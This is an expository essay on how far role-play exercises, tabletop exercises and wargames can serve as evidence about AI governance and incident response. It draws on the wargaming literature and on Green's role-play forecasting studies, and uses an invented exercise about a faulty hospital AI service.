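# How valid are role-play exercises as evidence about AI governance and incident response?

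## What role-play exercises are and what validity means for them

A role-play exercise is an organised event in which people take roles in a fictional situation and make the decisions those roles involve. Armed forces, emergency services, ministries, companies and universities hold exercises to train staff, try out plans and think through events they have little or no experience of. Exercises about artificial intelligence are fairly recent. Officials may play a cabinet facing a failing AI service, or engineers and lawyers may play company managers deciding whether to release a new model. The organisers often publish what the players decided, and readers may treat those decisions as a forecast of what a real cabinet or company would do. Validity is the extent to which an exercise supports a conclusion like this, and it depends on how the exercise is used as well as how it is designed.

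A game, called a wargame in military usage, is an exercise in which the players' decisions affect what happens next, usually because opponents respond to them. PolicyEd's *Shall We Play a Game* (2023), a lesson from the Hoover Institution, lists four distinguishing features of wargames: human players, immersion in a scenario, rules, and outcomes that depend on the players' decisions. Wargames differ from computer simulations of combat, which have no human players, and from field exercises, which use actual military forces.

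Modern wargaming goes back to the Prussian army. Georg Leopold von Reisswitz and his son produced the first rules of its Kriegsspiel in 1812, for a game with dice, real terrain, limited intelligence and an experienced umpire, according to Connections UK, a conference of professional wargamers. The US Naval War College later adopted the method, and Admiral Chester Nimitz said that nothing in the Pacific war had come as a surprise except the kamikaze attacks. Murphy (2017), in *Wargames & the Scientific Method*, considers this somewhat exaggerated. During the Cold War, American officials and analysts also played out political crises. Games on Vietnam ended in a quagmire, but the lesson did not reach Lyndon Johnson's administration, according to the Harvard Political Review's *Games Without Frontiers*. Health and cyber agencies also adopted role-play exercises. Dougherty, in *It's Time to Rethink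 Our Wargames*, recalls several high-profile pandemic exercises in the years before COVID-19. AI exercises are the most recent. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) traces the game Intelligence Rising back to an unstructured role-play in 2017.

### A two-hour tabletop exercise from invitation to report

In a tabletop exercise, the players talk through a scenario in stages without operating any real systems. Suppose a government wants to know how its cabinet would handle a fault in an AI service that most of the country's hospitals use to sort referrals by urgency. (This example is invented, but its parts come from American guides for emergency planners.) The organisers first set objectives, such as finding out who would order a shutdown and on what evidence. They then invite ten people, most of whom will play their own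 roles. A junior official will play the prime minister, who is too busy to attend.

Each player receives a situation manual with the scenario and anything else their role requires. The *What to Expect Guide* (2024) from Secure Community Network, a security organisation for Jewish communities in North America, mentions other material that only planners, facilitators and evaluators see. At two o'clock the facilitator, who leads the discussion, presents the opening situation, in which the service has marked urgent cases as routine at three hospitals and two patients have died. The players discuss what they know and whom they would call. The first inject, new information prepared by the organisers, arrives after half an hour. It is a message from the developer, who admits that the fault may affect every hospital but cannot confirm this before morning. A second inject arrives at three o'clock.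 A newspaper has the story, and hospital managers warn that without the service they will have to cancel a day's appointments. The group argues for a quarter of an hour, and then the acting prime minister orders a shutdown.

The referee must now decide what the shutdown does. Some organisers call this person an adjudicator, an umpire or a white cell, and in a small exercise the facilitator often does the job too. Here the referee rules that the hospitals fall back on paper and that waiting times double by evening. She is using her own judgement, because the scenario did not specify these effects, and everything the players do next depends on her ruling.

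Not every tabletop exercise needs such a ruling. *Exercise Descriptions*, from the US federal emergency agency FEMA, includes a basic version in which the scenario stays constant while the group works through a list of problems. In a more advanced version, scripted messages change the situation, and the organisers work the players' decisions into what follows. In larger exercises, where real staff carry out real procedures, controllers draw the injects from a master list of scripted events and expected actions. According to NACCHO, the American association of local health departments, the list ensures that the events needed for the objectives take place. Scripting also limits the evidence an exercise can provide. If the newspaper story breaks at three whatever the players do, the exercise cannot show whether an earlier public statement would have softened its effect.

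A notetaker, called an evaluator in the American guides, sits at the side with a form. The form templates in *AP HSEEP TTX in a Box EDT Instructions*, a kit for exercise planners, list "Expected Player Actions" for each area the evaluator watches. These forms work well for checking whether players followed a plan, but they are less useful to a researcher who wants to know which options the group dropped or who persuaded whom.

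The last twenty minutes go to the debrief, which practitioners call a hot wash. The *Facilitator / Evaluator Handbook* (2020), part of a ready-made exercise package from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, suggests questions about achievements, gaps, next steps and what the players got out of the day. Evaluators collect any information they missed, then hand out feedback forms. The organisers use the forms, the notes and the facilitator's observations to write an after-action report with a plan for improvements. A reader may learn from the report that the cabinet favoured an early shutdown, but that finding rests on one run (one playing of the exercise from start to finish), ten people, a stand-in prime minister and a referee's guess about waiting times.

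### The main forms

The terms for these exercises vary in meaning, and "seminar" causes the most confusion. FEMA uses it for an orientation session in which staff hear about plans, policies and procedures. Wargamers use "seminar game" for a discussion in which experts argue, make decisions and learn the consequences from a referee. Selway (2025) ranks the seminar game one step above a BOGSAT, the wargaming term for a "bunch of guys sitting around talking". A report that mentions a seminar may therefore describe a talk, a conversation or a simple game, and readers can tell which only from the procedure.

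Matrix games are wargames played through argument. A player proposes an action, explains what it should achieve and defends the reasoning. Other players challenge or support the claim, and then a referee or an agreed procedure settles what happens. In the hospital scenario, the player for the developer might argue that her engineers can repair the model overnight because they have already found the faulty update. The player for the health ministry might answer that no hospital will accept an untested repair. ShadowBox Training's *Matrix Games* credits the form to Chris Engle, a clinical social worker at Indiana University who wanted wargames built on words instead of numbers. Gruetzemacher and colleagues instead describe games in which a matrix helps to score actions by the resources that players commit to them. The two descriptions imply quite different records, so a reader cannot tell from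 the label alone how the organisers reached an outcome.

In multi-day games, teams compete against each other and the effects of their moves build up. These games take far more time and staff than any other form. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that planning takes months to a year or more, and that play can last longer than a week and requires a large staff of referees, facilitators and notetakers. They place the decision game, in which players respond to a prompt and then explain their answers, among the least demanding forms. It takes one or two hours and works almost as well online.

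| Form | Cost | Freedom of action | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seminar discussion | An hour or two, little preparation | Players may say anything, but the situation does not change in response | Opinions and the reasons for them |
| Tabletop exercise | A few hours, plus the writing of a scenario and injects | Players choose at set points; a script or a facilitator supplies what follows | A handful of decisions, with the discussion around them |
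| Matrix game | Few materials, but a skilled referee | Players may try whatever they can argue for | Arguments for and against each action, and the rulings on them |
| Multi-day game | Days of play, months of planning, a large staff | Wide, within the rules, against opponents who react | Long chains of moves and counter-moves |

A week-long game shows how one crisis unfolded among one set of people. For the same money, an organiser could run a short exercise many times and see how much the outcome varies, so a more detailed exercise does not necessarily give better evidence. Giving players freedom of action creates another difficulty, which Shubik and Brewer (1971) recorded in *Methodological Advances in Political Gaming*, written at RAND, the American research institute. Critics considered free-form games unscientific because nobody could replicate them, while rigid games excluded any interesting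 course of action that the designers had not foreseen. Matrix games are close to free-form. Mouat (2025), in *Wargaming lecture*, recommends games of this family as portable and flexible, but warns that they need subtle qualitative analysis.

### What organisers want from an exercise

Murphy sorts wargames by who is supposed to learn from them. In training and education it is the players. Training presumes that a right response exists and drills it, while education aims at habits of mind for situations that have no fixed answer. In research it is the people who run the game and study it, either to arrive at hypotheses or to test them. (Many practitioners doubt that games can test hypotheses at all; Murphy argues that they can.)

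Research exercises also differ in their aims. An organiser exploring a problem wants to find out which actors and difficulties matter. Comparing options requires running the same situation several times with one thing changed, and testing a plan requires a standard for judging the result. Defence ministries run separate games for some of these purposes. *AI and Wargaming* (2020) distinguishes very large games, with up to hundreds of participants, that test a whole military force from end to end, from smaller games that replay a single plan to examine the points where human decisions could change its course. The wording of the question also limits the answer. War on the Rocks' *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame* advises officials who commission games that a broad question tends to yield topics for further analysis, while a focused one tends to yield more specific hypotheses.

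The most useful classification of games for policy work comes from Elizabeth Bartels, a researcher at RAND. Her 2020 study, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues summarise, describes four types. *System exploration* games draw out how experts understand a problem and how they think it may develop. The hospital exercise would be of this type if it were meant to show how news of a fault travels between developer, hospitals and ministers. *Alternative conditions* games vary the circumstances of a decision to see what difference they make. For example, some cabinets might hear that the developer is a domestic company and others that it is foreign. In *innovation* games, players look for unusual options, which could include a way to keep the service running under doctors' supervision. *Evaluation* games test players' actions against a standard, such as the government's own incident plan.

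Each type can fail in a different way. A system exploration game can be no more accurate than the experts' understanding of the system. An alternative conditions game is valid only if the cabinets differed in nothing but the condition being tested. An innovation game may succeed even if the players behave quite unlike ministers, since a good idea can be judged on its merits. An evaluation game may accurately show that players departed from a plan when the plan itself needed correcting.

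### Internal validity, external validity, reliability and replicability

*Internal validity* concerns whether the thing the designers changed caused the difference between runs. Suppose six cabinets play with a foreign developer and six with a domestic one, and the first group shuts the service down more often. If a brisk facilitator led all the foreign runs and a patient one led the rest, nobody can tell whether the developer's nationality or the facilitator made the difference. PolicyEd uses the term somewhat more broadly, to mean control over biases in the scenario and rules that push players towards an outcome.

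*External validity* is the extent to which what happened in the exercise would also happen in the real institution, and it is the kind of validity that matters most to a government reading the report. The players shut the service down within an hour and a half. A real cabinet would have lawyers, a coalition partner and hospital managers on the telephone, and might wait two days. PolicyEd ties external validity to a game that players find believable enough to act as they would in life, and separately calls for players whose expertise and background match those of the real decision-makers. A junior official playing the prime minister does not meet the second requirement, however seriously he takes the part.

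Researchers who defend wargames often appeal to the related idea of ecological validity, meaning how closely the setting of a study resembles that of the real decision. Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022), for example, stress it in *Wargaming for International Relations research*. Resemblance is a reason to expect similar behaviour, but it is not proof, because an organiser can copy a cabinet room in every physical detail and still leave out the fear of losing an election.

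*Reliability* means that the same measurement gives consistent results. If two notetakers watch the same run, and one writes that the cabinet agreed to shut the service down while the other writes that the prime minister overruled a divided cabinet, the record itself is unreliable. *Replicability* further requires that other organisers, with other players and referees, get similar results from the same design. If an institute in another city runs the hospital scenario with its own officials and four cabinets out of five keep the service going, the first result probably depended heavily on who took part.

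A result can be reliable and replicable but still be very weak evidence about what a real cabinet would do. For example, twenty runs may all end in a shutdown, under different referees and with notetakers in full agreement, because the scenario offers no other sensible choice. A real cabinet might find a third option or put off the decision.

### Why good training can be poor evidence

The hospital exercise may be very useful to the officials who take part. They discover that no one knows who holds the legal power to suspend the service, they meet the developer's head of safety, and they lose less time when a real fault occurs. They can gain all this even if the fictional shutdown does not resemble what the real cabinet would have decided. Murphy gives the example of James Lacey, who teaches strategy at the US Marine Corps War College and had students play a commercial wargame on the Peloponnesian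 War. Each team found that its side lacked the resources for everything it wanted and had to choose. That was the lesson Lacey intended, and the students could learn it even though the game's result is not evidence about the historical Athens.

Murphy applies a principle from computer simulation, that a model need only be accurate enough for its intended use. An exercise accurate enough for practising a telephone chain may be far too crude to predict a cabinet vote. An exercise's purpose can also make it weaker evidence. Organisers sometimes hold a wargame to win participants over to a concept they have already chosen, and the players' agreement then gives little reason to think the concept is sound.

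The same qualities that make exercises good at teaching can also entrench mistakes. In an essay on games in military education, Bartels warns of "a very real chance" that role-playing students come away with false beliefs that play has deeply reinforced, and she recommends activities afterwards to correct them. Senior officials run a similar risk. According to PolicyEd, they often rely on lessons from games they once played in, and they can find a vivid game far more persuasive than a model. This confidence reflects how strongly the experience affected the players, and it would be just as high if the referee's guess about waiting times had been wrong.

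People usually cite the Naval War College games between the world wars as proof that one programme can do both jobs, and Bartels accepts that they succeeded. But she points out that the innovation came from running the games many times over years, with changes to scenario, roles and rules, while a permanent staff analysed the results between runs. Students played the games as a class exercise, and only the staff could compare results across classes.

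## What an exercise can show in principle, and how much realism it needs

The hospital exercise ended in a shutdown after an hour and a half, and a reader could draw three conclusions from it. The weakest, a *possibility claim*, is that a cabinet could order a shutdown without knowing whether it has the legal power to do so, a situation the incident plan had overlooked. A stronger one, a *tendency claim*, is that cabinets in this position tend to shut such a service down early. The strongest, a *comparison claim*, is that a rule letting the health minister act alone works better than a rule requiring the whole cabinet to agree. An exercise must meet different conditions to support each claim.

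### What each claim needs

One run can support a claim that something is possible, because a single example is enough. The reader needs a record of the steps, so that someone who knows the institution can check whether it could take each one in reality. Some discoveries need little checking. Robert Rubel, then head of wargaming at the US Naval War College, describes in *The Epistemology of War Gaming* (2006) a homeland security game in which a state emergency agency learned that it had to request federal help formally and could not just expect it to arrive. Anyone could look up that rule after the game. New ideas can also be judged separately from the game that produced them. According to RAND's *A focus on gaming for research*, the idea for the hotline between Washington and Moscow came from a RAND game in 1961. The hotline's usefulness did not depend on whether the players had behaved like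 Kennedy and Khrushchev.

Longer chains of events are harder to check, but analysts can examine them one link at a time. David Banks, who teaches wargaming at King's College London, gives an example in a Lux Capital interview, *Why immersion — and not realism — is critical for wargaming*. In a game his group built for NATO, South Korea had built nuclear weapons in response to North Korean threats. The experts playing the United States wanted a costly signal that would reassure Japan and keep it from doing the same, so they recognised Taiwan, although China had not invaded it. Banks suspects that most people in the room would have ruled out recognition if asked beforehand. The game gives analysts a possible route to recognition, without showing that it is likely, and they can start by checking whether recognition would reassure Tokyo.

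A claim about what officials tend to do needs players who decide as the officials would, and enough independent groups to distinguish a pattern from chance. Suppose a share *p* of comparable groups would order a shutdown. The chance that *n* independent runs all end in shutdown is then *pⁿ*. If we rule out any value of *p* that would make the observed result less than 5% likely, one shutdown in a single run excludes only values under 0.05. Five shutdowns in five runs exclude values under about 0.55, and twenty in twenty exclude values under about 0.86. Five unanimous runs therefore show little more than that most groups like these would choose shutdown. The calculation also accounts only for chance. If stand-ins take risks that ministers would avoid, even twenty runs will show how stand-ins behave rather than how ministers would.

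To support a comparison claim, the organisers must run the same situation under both rules. Niblack and Kanter (1990), in *Superpower Crises in a Less Confrontational World*, found that research on crisis management required two things political-military games usually lacked: a system for recording play, and a design that let them change key variables and run the game again. A game with both is enough to show whether a rule changes what players decide. To show that the rule works better, the organisers also need to know what each decision leads to, and in the hospital exercise they have only a referee's guess about waiting times.

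A comparison between two rules can still be valid despite some faults that would invalidate a claim about how people tend to act. If players are too ready to shut the service down, by the same margin under both rules, the measured difference between the rules may still be accurate. But faults seldom affect both rules equally. If one rule lets a health minister act alone, she also takes the blame alone, and an exercise without blame will make her look more decisive than a real minister would be.

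### How far the theory goes

Rubel justifies using such an imprecise method with a scale that John Hanley, another wargaming specialist, devised for sorting problems by what is unknown about them. Some unknowns are statistical, such as the chance that a submarine is in a given patch of sea, and an analyst can calculate with them. An opponent's choices are harder to analyze. At the far end of the scale are problems that people understand too poorly to set out in either of these ways, and Rubel puts most questions about war there. Games suit these problems because games are loosely structured too, but the knowledge they produce is then only "indicative". It points to possibilities and potential causal links, and someone still has to judge whether they hold in the case at hand.

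This account favours possibility claims, but Rubel makes an exception that matters for incident-response exercises. When a game concerns command and control, the players really do pass on messages and give orders, even though the war is fictional. He would treat observations of that activity like experimental data, with less confidence if the game ran only once. If a notetaker in the hospital exercise had timed the twelve minutes it took the developer's warning to reach the acting prime minister, that would be a fact about real people using a real procedure, whereas the number of cancelled appointments would be part of the story.

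Rubel is much more sceptical about counting results across different games. One large military organisation gave a finding more weight the more games it appeared in. But the same senior experts attended many of the games and repeated their opinions, so the count partly reflected who was invited. Organisers may also impose an event that is later counted as a result. Rubel imagines two games in which the same type of ship is sunk. One game tests the ship's defences, while in the other the umpires sink ships to see how headquarters handles the reports.

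Yuna Huh Wong, a researcher at RAND, argues in *How Can Gaming Help Test Your Theory?* (2016) that a wargame cannot prove a theory. Too many variables change at once to isolate a cause, what happens in play may not carry over to reality, and the same players may produce a different result next time for untraceable reasons. But she thinks a game can count against a theory if a good scenario and a believable chain of events lead to something the theory rules out.

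Wong's asymmetry between disproof and proof holds, but only for a narrow set of theories. One contrary run can cast doubt on a theory that allows no exceptions, such as the theory that ministers never overrule a developer's engineers. Most theories about institutions describe what usually happens, so a single exception is weak evidence against them. The argument that games cannot prove a theory is also weaker for some designs. Repeated runs with random assignment, as in the later experiments on who plays, can deal with uncontrolled variables and variation between runs, but they don't reduce the doubt about whether a game reflects reality. Wong recommends combining many games with other studies, and asking players in the debrief what would have to be true for their conclusions to be wrong.

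Peter Perla and Ed McGrady, two American wargame designers, offer a reason to think that play does carry over to real decisions. According to a summary of their article in World Politics Review's *Over the Horizon*, games draw their power from storytelling, which gives gain and loss psychological weight and players a stake in the outcome, so their decisions become more realistic. It is easy to believe that players become emotionally involved. Wong watched a State Department participant, playing a host government, turn red and raise her voice at the United States, her own employer. But her anger is poor evidence that a real host government would have made the same choices, because people can be wholly caught up in a role and still misunderstand it.

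Ellison and Shepherd (2024) propose a more modest standard in *Might Wargaming be Another Instance Where "Anything You Can Do, AI Can Do Better"?*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. They consider a game's findings valid if the decisions faithfully reflect how the players understand the situation. Success in the game does not establish validity, since dice may have decided it. They concede that two players can reach the same decision from quite different understandings, so the organisers need to learn the players' reasoning as well as their choices. By this standard, an exercise could be entirely valid as a record of how ten officials think about a faulty AI service. It would take a further inference to predict what the cabinet would do once lawyers and a coalition partner had their say.

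### Levine against Schelling and Jones

Much of this argument took place inside RAND in 1964, when Robert Levine, Thomas Schelling and William Jones circulated drafts on the merits of crisis games through the internal mail (*Crisis Games and RAND*, 2007). Levine republished the drafts in 1991 as *Crisis games 27 years later* (Levine, Schelling and Jones) because he thought the issues were still relevant.

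Levine feared that games make a plausible future feel probable, because players spend hours inside one scenario and it becomes more real to them than the futures nobody played. He also thought that games combine "ersatz history", a scenario some way removed from present events, with "ersatz people", players who lack the characteristics of the leaders they represent. In his view, these distortions damaged even the hypotheses that games produced. Finally, he worried that if a report words a result so that it can pass for a confirmed policy conclusion, there is a good chance that someone will read it as one.

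Schelling, who later won the Nobel Prize in economics, replied that a game can produce misperception, bargaining, bluff and intimidation, which one analyst, or a team working together, cannot produce alone. This is because a game, as he defined it, has at least two separate centres of decision, and neither knows the other's plans or has all of its information. He also argued that people cannot judge how obvious something is to others when they already know it. Someone who hides a face in a drawing cannot stop seeing it, so he has to show the drawing to another person to learn how hard the face is to find. Similarly, the organisers of the hospital exercise know that a software update caused the fault, so they cannot tell how soon a cabinet would suspect it.

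Jones responded to the charge of ersatz history. He argued that a designer could start from today's newspapers and add only future equipment, because disputes such as the one between Greece and Turkey over Cyprus tend to last. He thought this was a better guide to future forces and weapons than some alternatives, such as refighting the last war, though he did not claim it was perfect.

The three were partly answering different questions. Schelling's case is convincing for possibility claims, and Levine's objections matter little there if someone checks the possibility afterwards. Levine is more convincing on tendency claims, because separate rooms and secret plans do not turn a junior official into a prime minister, and neither reply addresses that. Jones's defence is comparative, so its strength depends on how well the alternatives perform, which Kesten Green later measured in forecasting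 tests. Jones's recipe also assumes that institutions and quarrels change more slowly than equipment. That was reasonable for Cyprus, but less so for a government office that did not exist two years ago and oversees systems that change every few months.

*Simulation of Decisionmaking in Crises* (Averch and Lavin, 1964) compared decisions in three RAND games with those in real crises and considered whether violence escalated differently. A decade later, *Gaming* (Brewer, 1974) still listed validation methods among the open technical issues. Banks reports on his research page, *wargaming research*, that many professionals call wargaming an art and conclude that it cannot be evaluated systematically.

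### Why players decide differently from officials

Players face no real stakes, and according to Rubel they tend to be more aggressive than commanders with lives in their hands. In Cold War games, the players on the American side often lost amphibious groups because they had left them in exposed positions. Nobody would drown, and the game had a known end, so there was no "tomorrow" to save ships for. This is an experienced observer's judgement, not backed by counts, and it does not show which way a civilian exercise will err. Players may shut a service down too soon because they will never meet the patients whose appointments they cancel, or leave it running too long because they will never face an inquiry. Readers therefore cannot correct for missing stakes by assuming that real officials would be more cautious.

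A player in an exercise has no organisation behind them. A real minister learns of a problem through staff, who select and soften the news, and acts through other staff, who object, delay and sometimes refuse. In an exercise, an order usually takes effect as soon as the player gives it. Rubel notes that when a senior player puts subordinate commanders in danger, those commanders are not there to protest.

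The Naval War College's Global game of 2000 shows how this can spoil a finding. The scenario put the American side on the brink of a war in which it had to act fast to avoid catastrophic losses. A small cell of experts stood in for the whole national leadership, and the game's directors pressed it to decide quickly and aggressively. The players below it were able to strike first and won a crushing victory, and the report praised the speed of command that computer networks had made possible. Rubel, who watched the game, considers that conclusion invalid because no national leadership would have worked like that cell. The missing organisation was one level above the naval officers, so they could not have made up for it by playing their own parts well.

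Compressing time in an exercise can distort how a group makes decisions. If two hours of play represent two days, a 15-minute argument takes up six hours of the fictional crisis. Organisers can cut out nights, travel and waiting, but players need as long to talk as they would in real life, so discussion takes up a larger share of the time and whatever would have happened between meetings is lost. A real cabinet might wait overnight, consult a lawyer in the morning and change its mind. Fixed decision points add to the distortion because they force an answer when a real group might have postponed one. If the exercise is meant to show how groups tend to behave, postponement may be the most important behaviour to observe.

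An exercise cannot test what its scenario assumes. Scenario writers often start with the crisis they want and work backwards to a history that produces it. The hospital scenario, for example, opens with urgent cases marked as routine and two patients dead. It is suitable for studying how a cabinet handles a known fault, but it cannot show whether ministers would have noticed the fault, because real warnings would have arrived mixed with false alarms and ordinary complaints.

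Players sometimes dispute the story or the forces they have been given, which wargamers call "fighting the scenario." Rubel sees this as a way to hedge against losing, but some of the objections may be correct, and a notetaker who dismisses them as bad sportsmanship loses expert criticism of the design. Ellison and Shepherd point out that when a scenario is thin, players fill the gaps themselves, and the game can drift far from the one its designers intended. Two cabinets that make different assumptions about the paper system are therefore facing different decisions.

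*Players may perform for their colleagues.* An official who admits that she does not understand the developer's message may suffer for it at work, whereas a bad decision in the fictional crisis does her no harm. She therefore has reason to follow the official plan, sound confident and agree with her superior. *Validity and Utility of Wargaming* (Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues, 2017), a report by a working group of wargamers, lists careerism among players as a barrier to good games, and adds that military organisations resist any game their own side might lose.

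Competitive players also perform for their opponents. Banks finds that experts slip into "gamer mode" and judge their own side's moves too kindly, so he sometimes stops play to remind them that authenticity matters more than victory. This seems to contradict Rubel, who expects players to try to win, and Ellison and Shepherd, who think that opposed objectives make people work harder at their decisions. Whether trying to win makes play less authentic depends largely on what winning means in the role. A player in the role of prime minister might try hard to minimise deaths and consider nothing else, while a real prime minister would weigh that goal against the next election and the cost of compensation.

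### Sponsors who steer the design

At a workshop in October 2017, Downes-Martin and colleagues split into two teams. One worked out what makes an honest game useful to defence officials, and the other asked how someone would design a game to deceive them. Several of the methods the second team listed don't require doctored data. The designer can let the sponsor lead the home side, put advocates of the new concept among the referees, set the game's boundaries to exclude rival options, or choose a period too short for the drawbacks to appear. If the developer paid for the hospital exercise, for example, the scenario might let ministers only repair the service or close it, leaving out the option of replacing it with a competitor's. The exercise could then mislead officials even if every player behaved honestly.

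The group borrows three risk factors from research on scientific fraud. In nearly all cases the culprits believed they already knew the answer, were under career pressure, and worked in a field where nobody expects to reproduce an experiment exactly. The group says all three factors are present in wargaming but do not prove deceit. Its catalogue of abuses is based on the experience of seventeen practitioners and does not measure how common the abuses are. Wong describes milder pressures from her nine years in the field. She says concept developers seldom invite people hostile to the concept, and sponsors feel bound to declare the game a success.

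Even after a sound game, the sponsor can steer the conclusions by choosing which results to consider. Before the battle of Midway in 1942, the staff of Japan's Combined Fleet played through its plan, and someone asked what would happen if American carriers ambushed the Japanese force while it raided the island. The planners seem to have ignored the question. Their plan relied on surprise, and they had no time to start again. Rubel notes that they did not even add searches in the area the ambush would come from.

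To address the problems it identified, the workshop sensibly recommends that an independent board review the scenario, assumptions and data, that the sponsor's side be able to lose, and that the sponsor play the opponent and never referee. The group also lists the sponsor's acceptance under usefulness and leaves it out of its working definition of validity. Acceptance affects whether anyone will use the findings but not whether they are true. One member, Gil Cardona, would nevertheless call a game valid if the sponsor leaves satisfied that it met its objectives, which would let the person with the most to gain from a particular result judge whether the game was valid.

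### Realism and immersion

Banks rejects realism as a measure of quality. He says that two wargames about the Second World War, one with eight pages of rules and the other with sixty-five, will resemble each other far more than they resemble the war. He relies instead on immersion. He expects players who are absorbed in a role, especially one close to their own expertise, to make choices closer to the real official's than they would in a survey. In his game about the diplomacy of 1914, flags and a gavel help immerse the players, as does competing with other people who may do something unexpected.

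Extra rules can obscure the decision the organisers want to study, and Rubel warns that too much detail does at least as much harm as leaving out something important. Like Murphy, he bases the level of detail on the exercise's purpose. Technology doesn't remove the need to make this choice. An essay in War on the Rocks argues that data-driven models and automated rulings don't necessarily make a game more rigorous. Banks explains why such tools work better for some subjects than for others. Designers know the range of a missile, and a flight simulator is accurate enough to teach someone a good deal about landing an aeroplane. But designers have no agreed way to measure national will or the strength of an interest group.

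Yet immersion cannot replace realism as the test of whether an exercise is good evidence. Banks mentions stories of nuclear specialists who arrive certain that they will never authorise a nuclear strike and then authorise one six hours later. The game may have exposed a pressure they had underestimated, or a flaw in its rules may have pushed them to strike. Their immersion is consistent with both explanations.

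RAND's earliest political-military games raise the same difficulty. In the 1950s, its mathematicians and social scientists disagreed about what nuclear weapons meant for war. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) reports that in their "Cold War Games", the mathematicians were quick to launch nuclear weapons and the social scientists held back. Banks, citing John Emery's research on RAND's games, attributes the contrast to design, because the more mathematical games escalated more and the others left more room for negotiation. But if the players differed as well as the rules, we cannot separate their effects from the contrast alone, and knowing which group was more immersed would not help.

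The dispute is easier to resolve if we separate the player's state of mind from the decision she faces. Immersion affects whether she takes the decision seriously, and the realism that matters affects whether it is the decision an official would face. A tendency claim needs both, but a possibility claim often needs little of either, as the rule about federal aid shows.

### Which details matter

A practical test of whether a detail needs to be realistic is whether changing it would give a sensible official a reason to act differently. By this test, who holds authority nearly always matters. If the law gives a medical regulator the power to order a suspension, the acting prime minister could not give the order he gives in the exercise, and the run is weak evidence about real shutdowns. The order in which people learn things also matters. In the exercise, the developer's warning arrives half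 an hour before the newspaper story. If the developer's lawyers held the warning back for a day in reality, ministers would see the story first, knowing less and under more pressure. Where people sit can matter for the same reason. If the developer is in the room, everyone hears her doubts, and the misunderstandings Schelling describes have little chance to arise.

| Detail in the hospital exercise | Does it need to match reality? |
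|---|---|
| Who may legally suspend the service | Yes, for any claim about who would act |
| When the developer's warning arrives | Yes, relative to the newspaper story and other news |
| What the developer knows and the cabinet does not | Yes, if the exercise is about disclosure or trust |
| How long hospitals can work on paper | Yes, if the organisers compare policies by their effects |
| How the AI model works inside | Only as far as it affects the time and risk of a repair |
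| Names of hospitals, furniture, letterheads | No, though they may help players to feel involved |

Which details need to be realistic depends on the question the exercise is meant to answer. An exercise on how ministers share out blame could leave the paper system vague, while one on hospital resilience would need to represent that system accurately but could leave out the ministers.

Banks applies the same reasoning to whole games. His slides for the 2025 Connections UK conference set out possible requirements for a game according to its purpose, and his reading list includes several works on process tracing, which follows cause and effect step by step through a single case. He also wants reports to grade a game's parts separately. He told Lux Capital that his group did this for a NATO game it had run fourteen times, telling readers which results to take seriously and which to disregard.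 A report on the hospital exercise could likewise grade the confusion over legal powers as reliable evidence, the early shutdown as weak evidence of what ministers would do, and the waiting times as results to ignore. Banks wants designers to rate the parts of their model before play begins, so that a welcome result cannot raise the grade. An outside reviewer would be a safer judge, because the designers would still be grading their own work.

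## Role-play forecasts tested against real decisions

One way to test external validity is a *disguised replay*, in which people role-play a past conflict without being told which one it is, and their decision is compared with the real one. J. Scott Armstrong, a forecasting researcher at the Wharton School, ran several in the 1980s. Kesten Green, then at Victoria University of Wellington, added more conflicts and compared role-play with other forecasting methods. Both treat the share of groups that reach a decision as its probability, so if four out of five groups end in a strike, they forecast an 80% chance of a strike.

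### One dispute from disguise to answer sheet

Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, used six real conflicts, including a pay dispute between nurses and their management. The nurses had gone on strike because management offered them a much smaller rise than it had already given intensive care nurses and junior doctors. With the cooperation of the main negotiators on both sides, Green wrote a description of the dispute that stopped before the settlement. In a later version, he changed the names of the people and organisations.

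Each group had five players: two managers, two union negotiators and a mediator. Green gave each player a single role sheet and asked them to adopt the role before reading about the dispute. The order matters because people interpret a case differently once they have a side. *Role Playing* (Armstrong, 2001) cites an experiment on a law case in which pairs who read their roles first reached different outcomes from pairs who read the case first.

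The players then put on name badges, introduced themselves in character and arranged their first meeting. They could improvise and talk privately as long as they stayed in their roles. The mediators waited elsewhere and discussed mediation until their group called them. If the two sides had not agreed after thirty minutes, they had to accept the mediator, a rule Green took from an employment law that had just come into force when the dispute took place. Most groups played for 45 minutes to an hour.

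At the end, each player marked the group's decision on a printed list or, if time had run out, the decision they thought the group would have reached. The result matched the real settlement in 18 of 22 groups (82%), while picking from the list at random would have been right 33% of the time. For comparison, Green gave other people the same description, all the role sheets and the same list, and asked them to predict the decision without playing or conferring.

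The nurses' dispute also shows two weaknesses in the procedure. The first version of the description used real names, so some players may have known more about the dispute than it contained. The two groups with experience of such disputes, union negotiators, managers and professional mediators, talked for an hour and a half without agreeing, then marked the correct answer when Green asked how the talks would have ended. Their forecasts therefore rested partly on their own judgement after the role-play, not on a decision reached during it.

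### Results over eight conflicts

In the 2002 study, role-play forecasts were right 64% of the time, compared with 37% for game theorists and 28% for people using unaided judgement. Game theorists use mathematics to study choices whose results depend on what others choose. Green (2005), in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, kept five of the six conflicts, dropping one in which the opposing party had been absent, and added three new ones. The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts for each conflict.

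| Conflict | What was in dispute | Chance | Students' judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists Protest | Dutch artists occupied a museum to demand state support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| 55% Pay Plan | American football players wanted a share of club revenue | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Distribution Channel | A manufacturer wanted to sell appliances through supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
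| Telco Takeover | A telephone company bid for a reluctant rival | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Zenith Investment | Steel managers disagreed about buying new plants | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| Personal Grievance | An employee contested her pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Water Dispute | Iraq and Syria neared war over the Euphrates | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses Dispute | Nurses struck over a pay offer | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
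| Average | | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

The averages give each conflict equal weight and cover 105 role-play forecasts, 101 by game theorists and 354 by students using their own judgement. (The working paper, *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement* (Green, 2004), gave the last two counts as 102 and 357, and the students' accuracy as 32%.) The results went against the expectations of people who attended talks on forecasting. Before some of these talks, Green and Armstrong had asked the audience how accurate each method would be. The median answer from 77 people was 40% for role-play by novices and 50% for game theorists.

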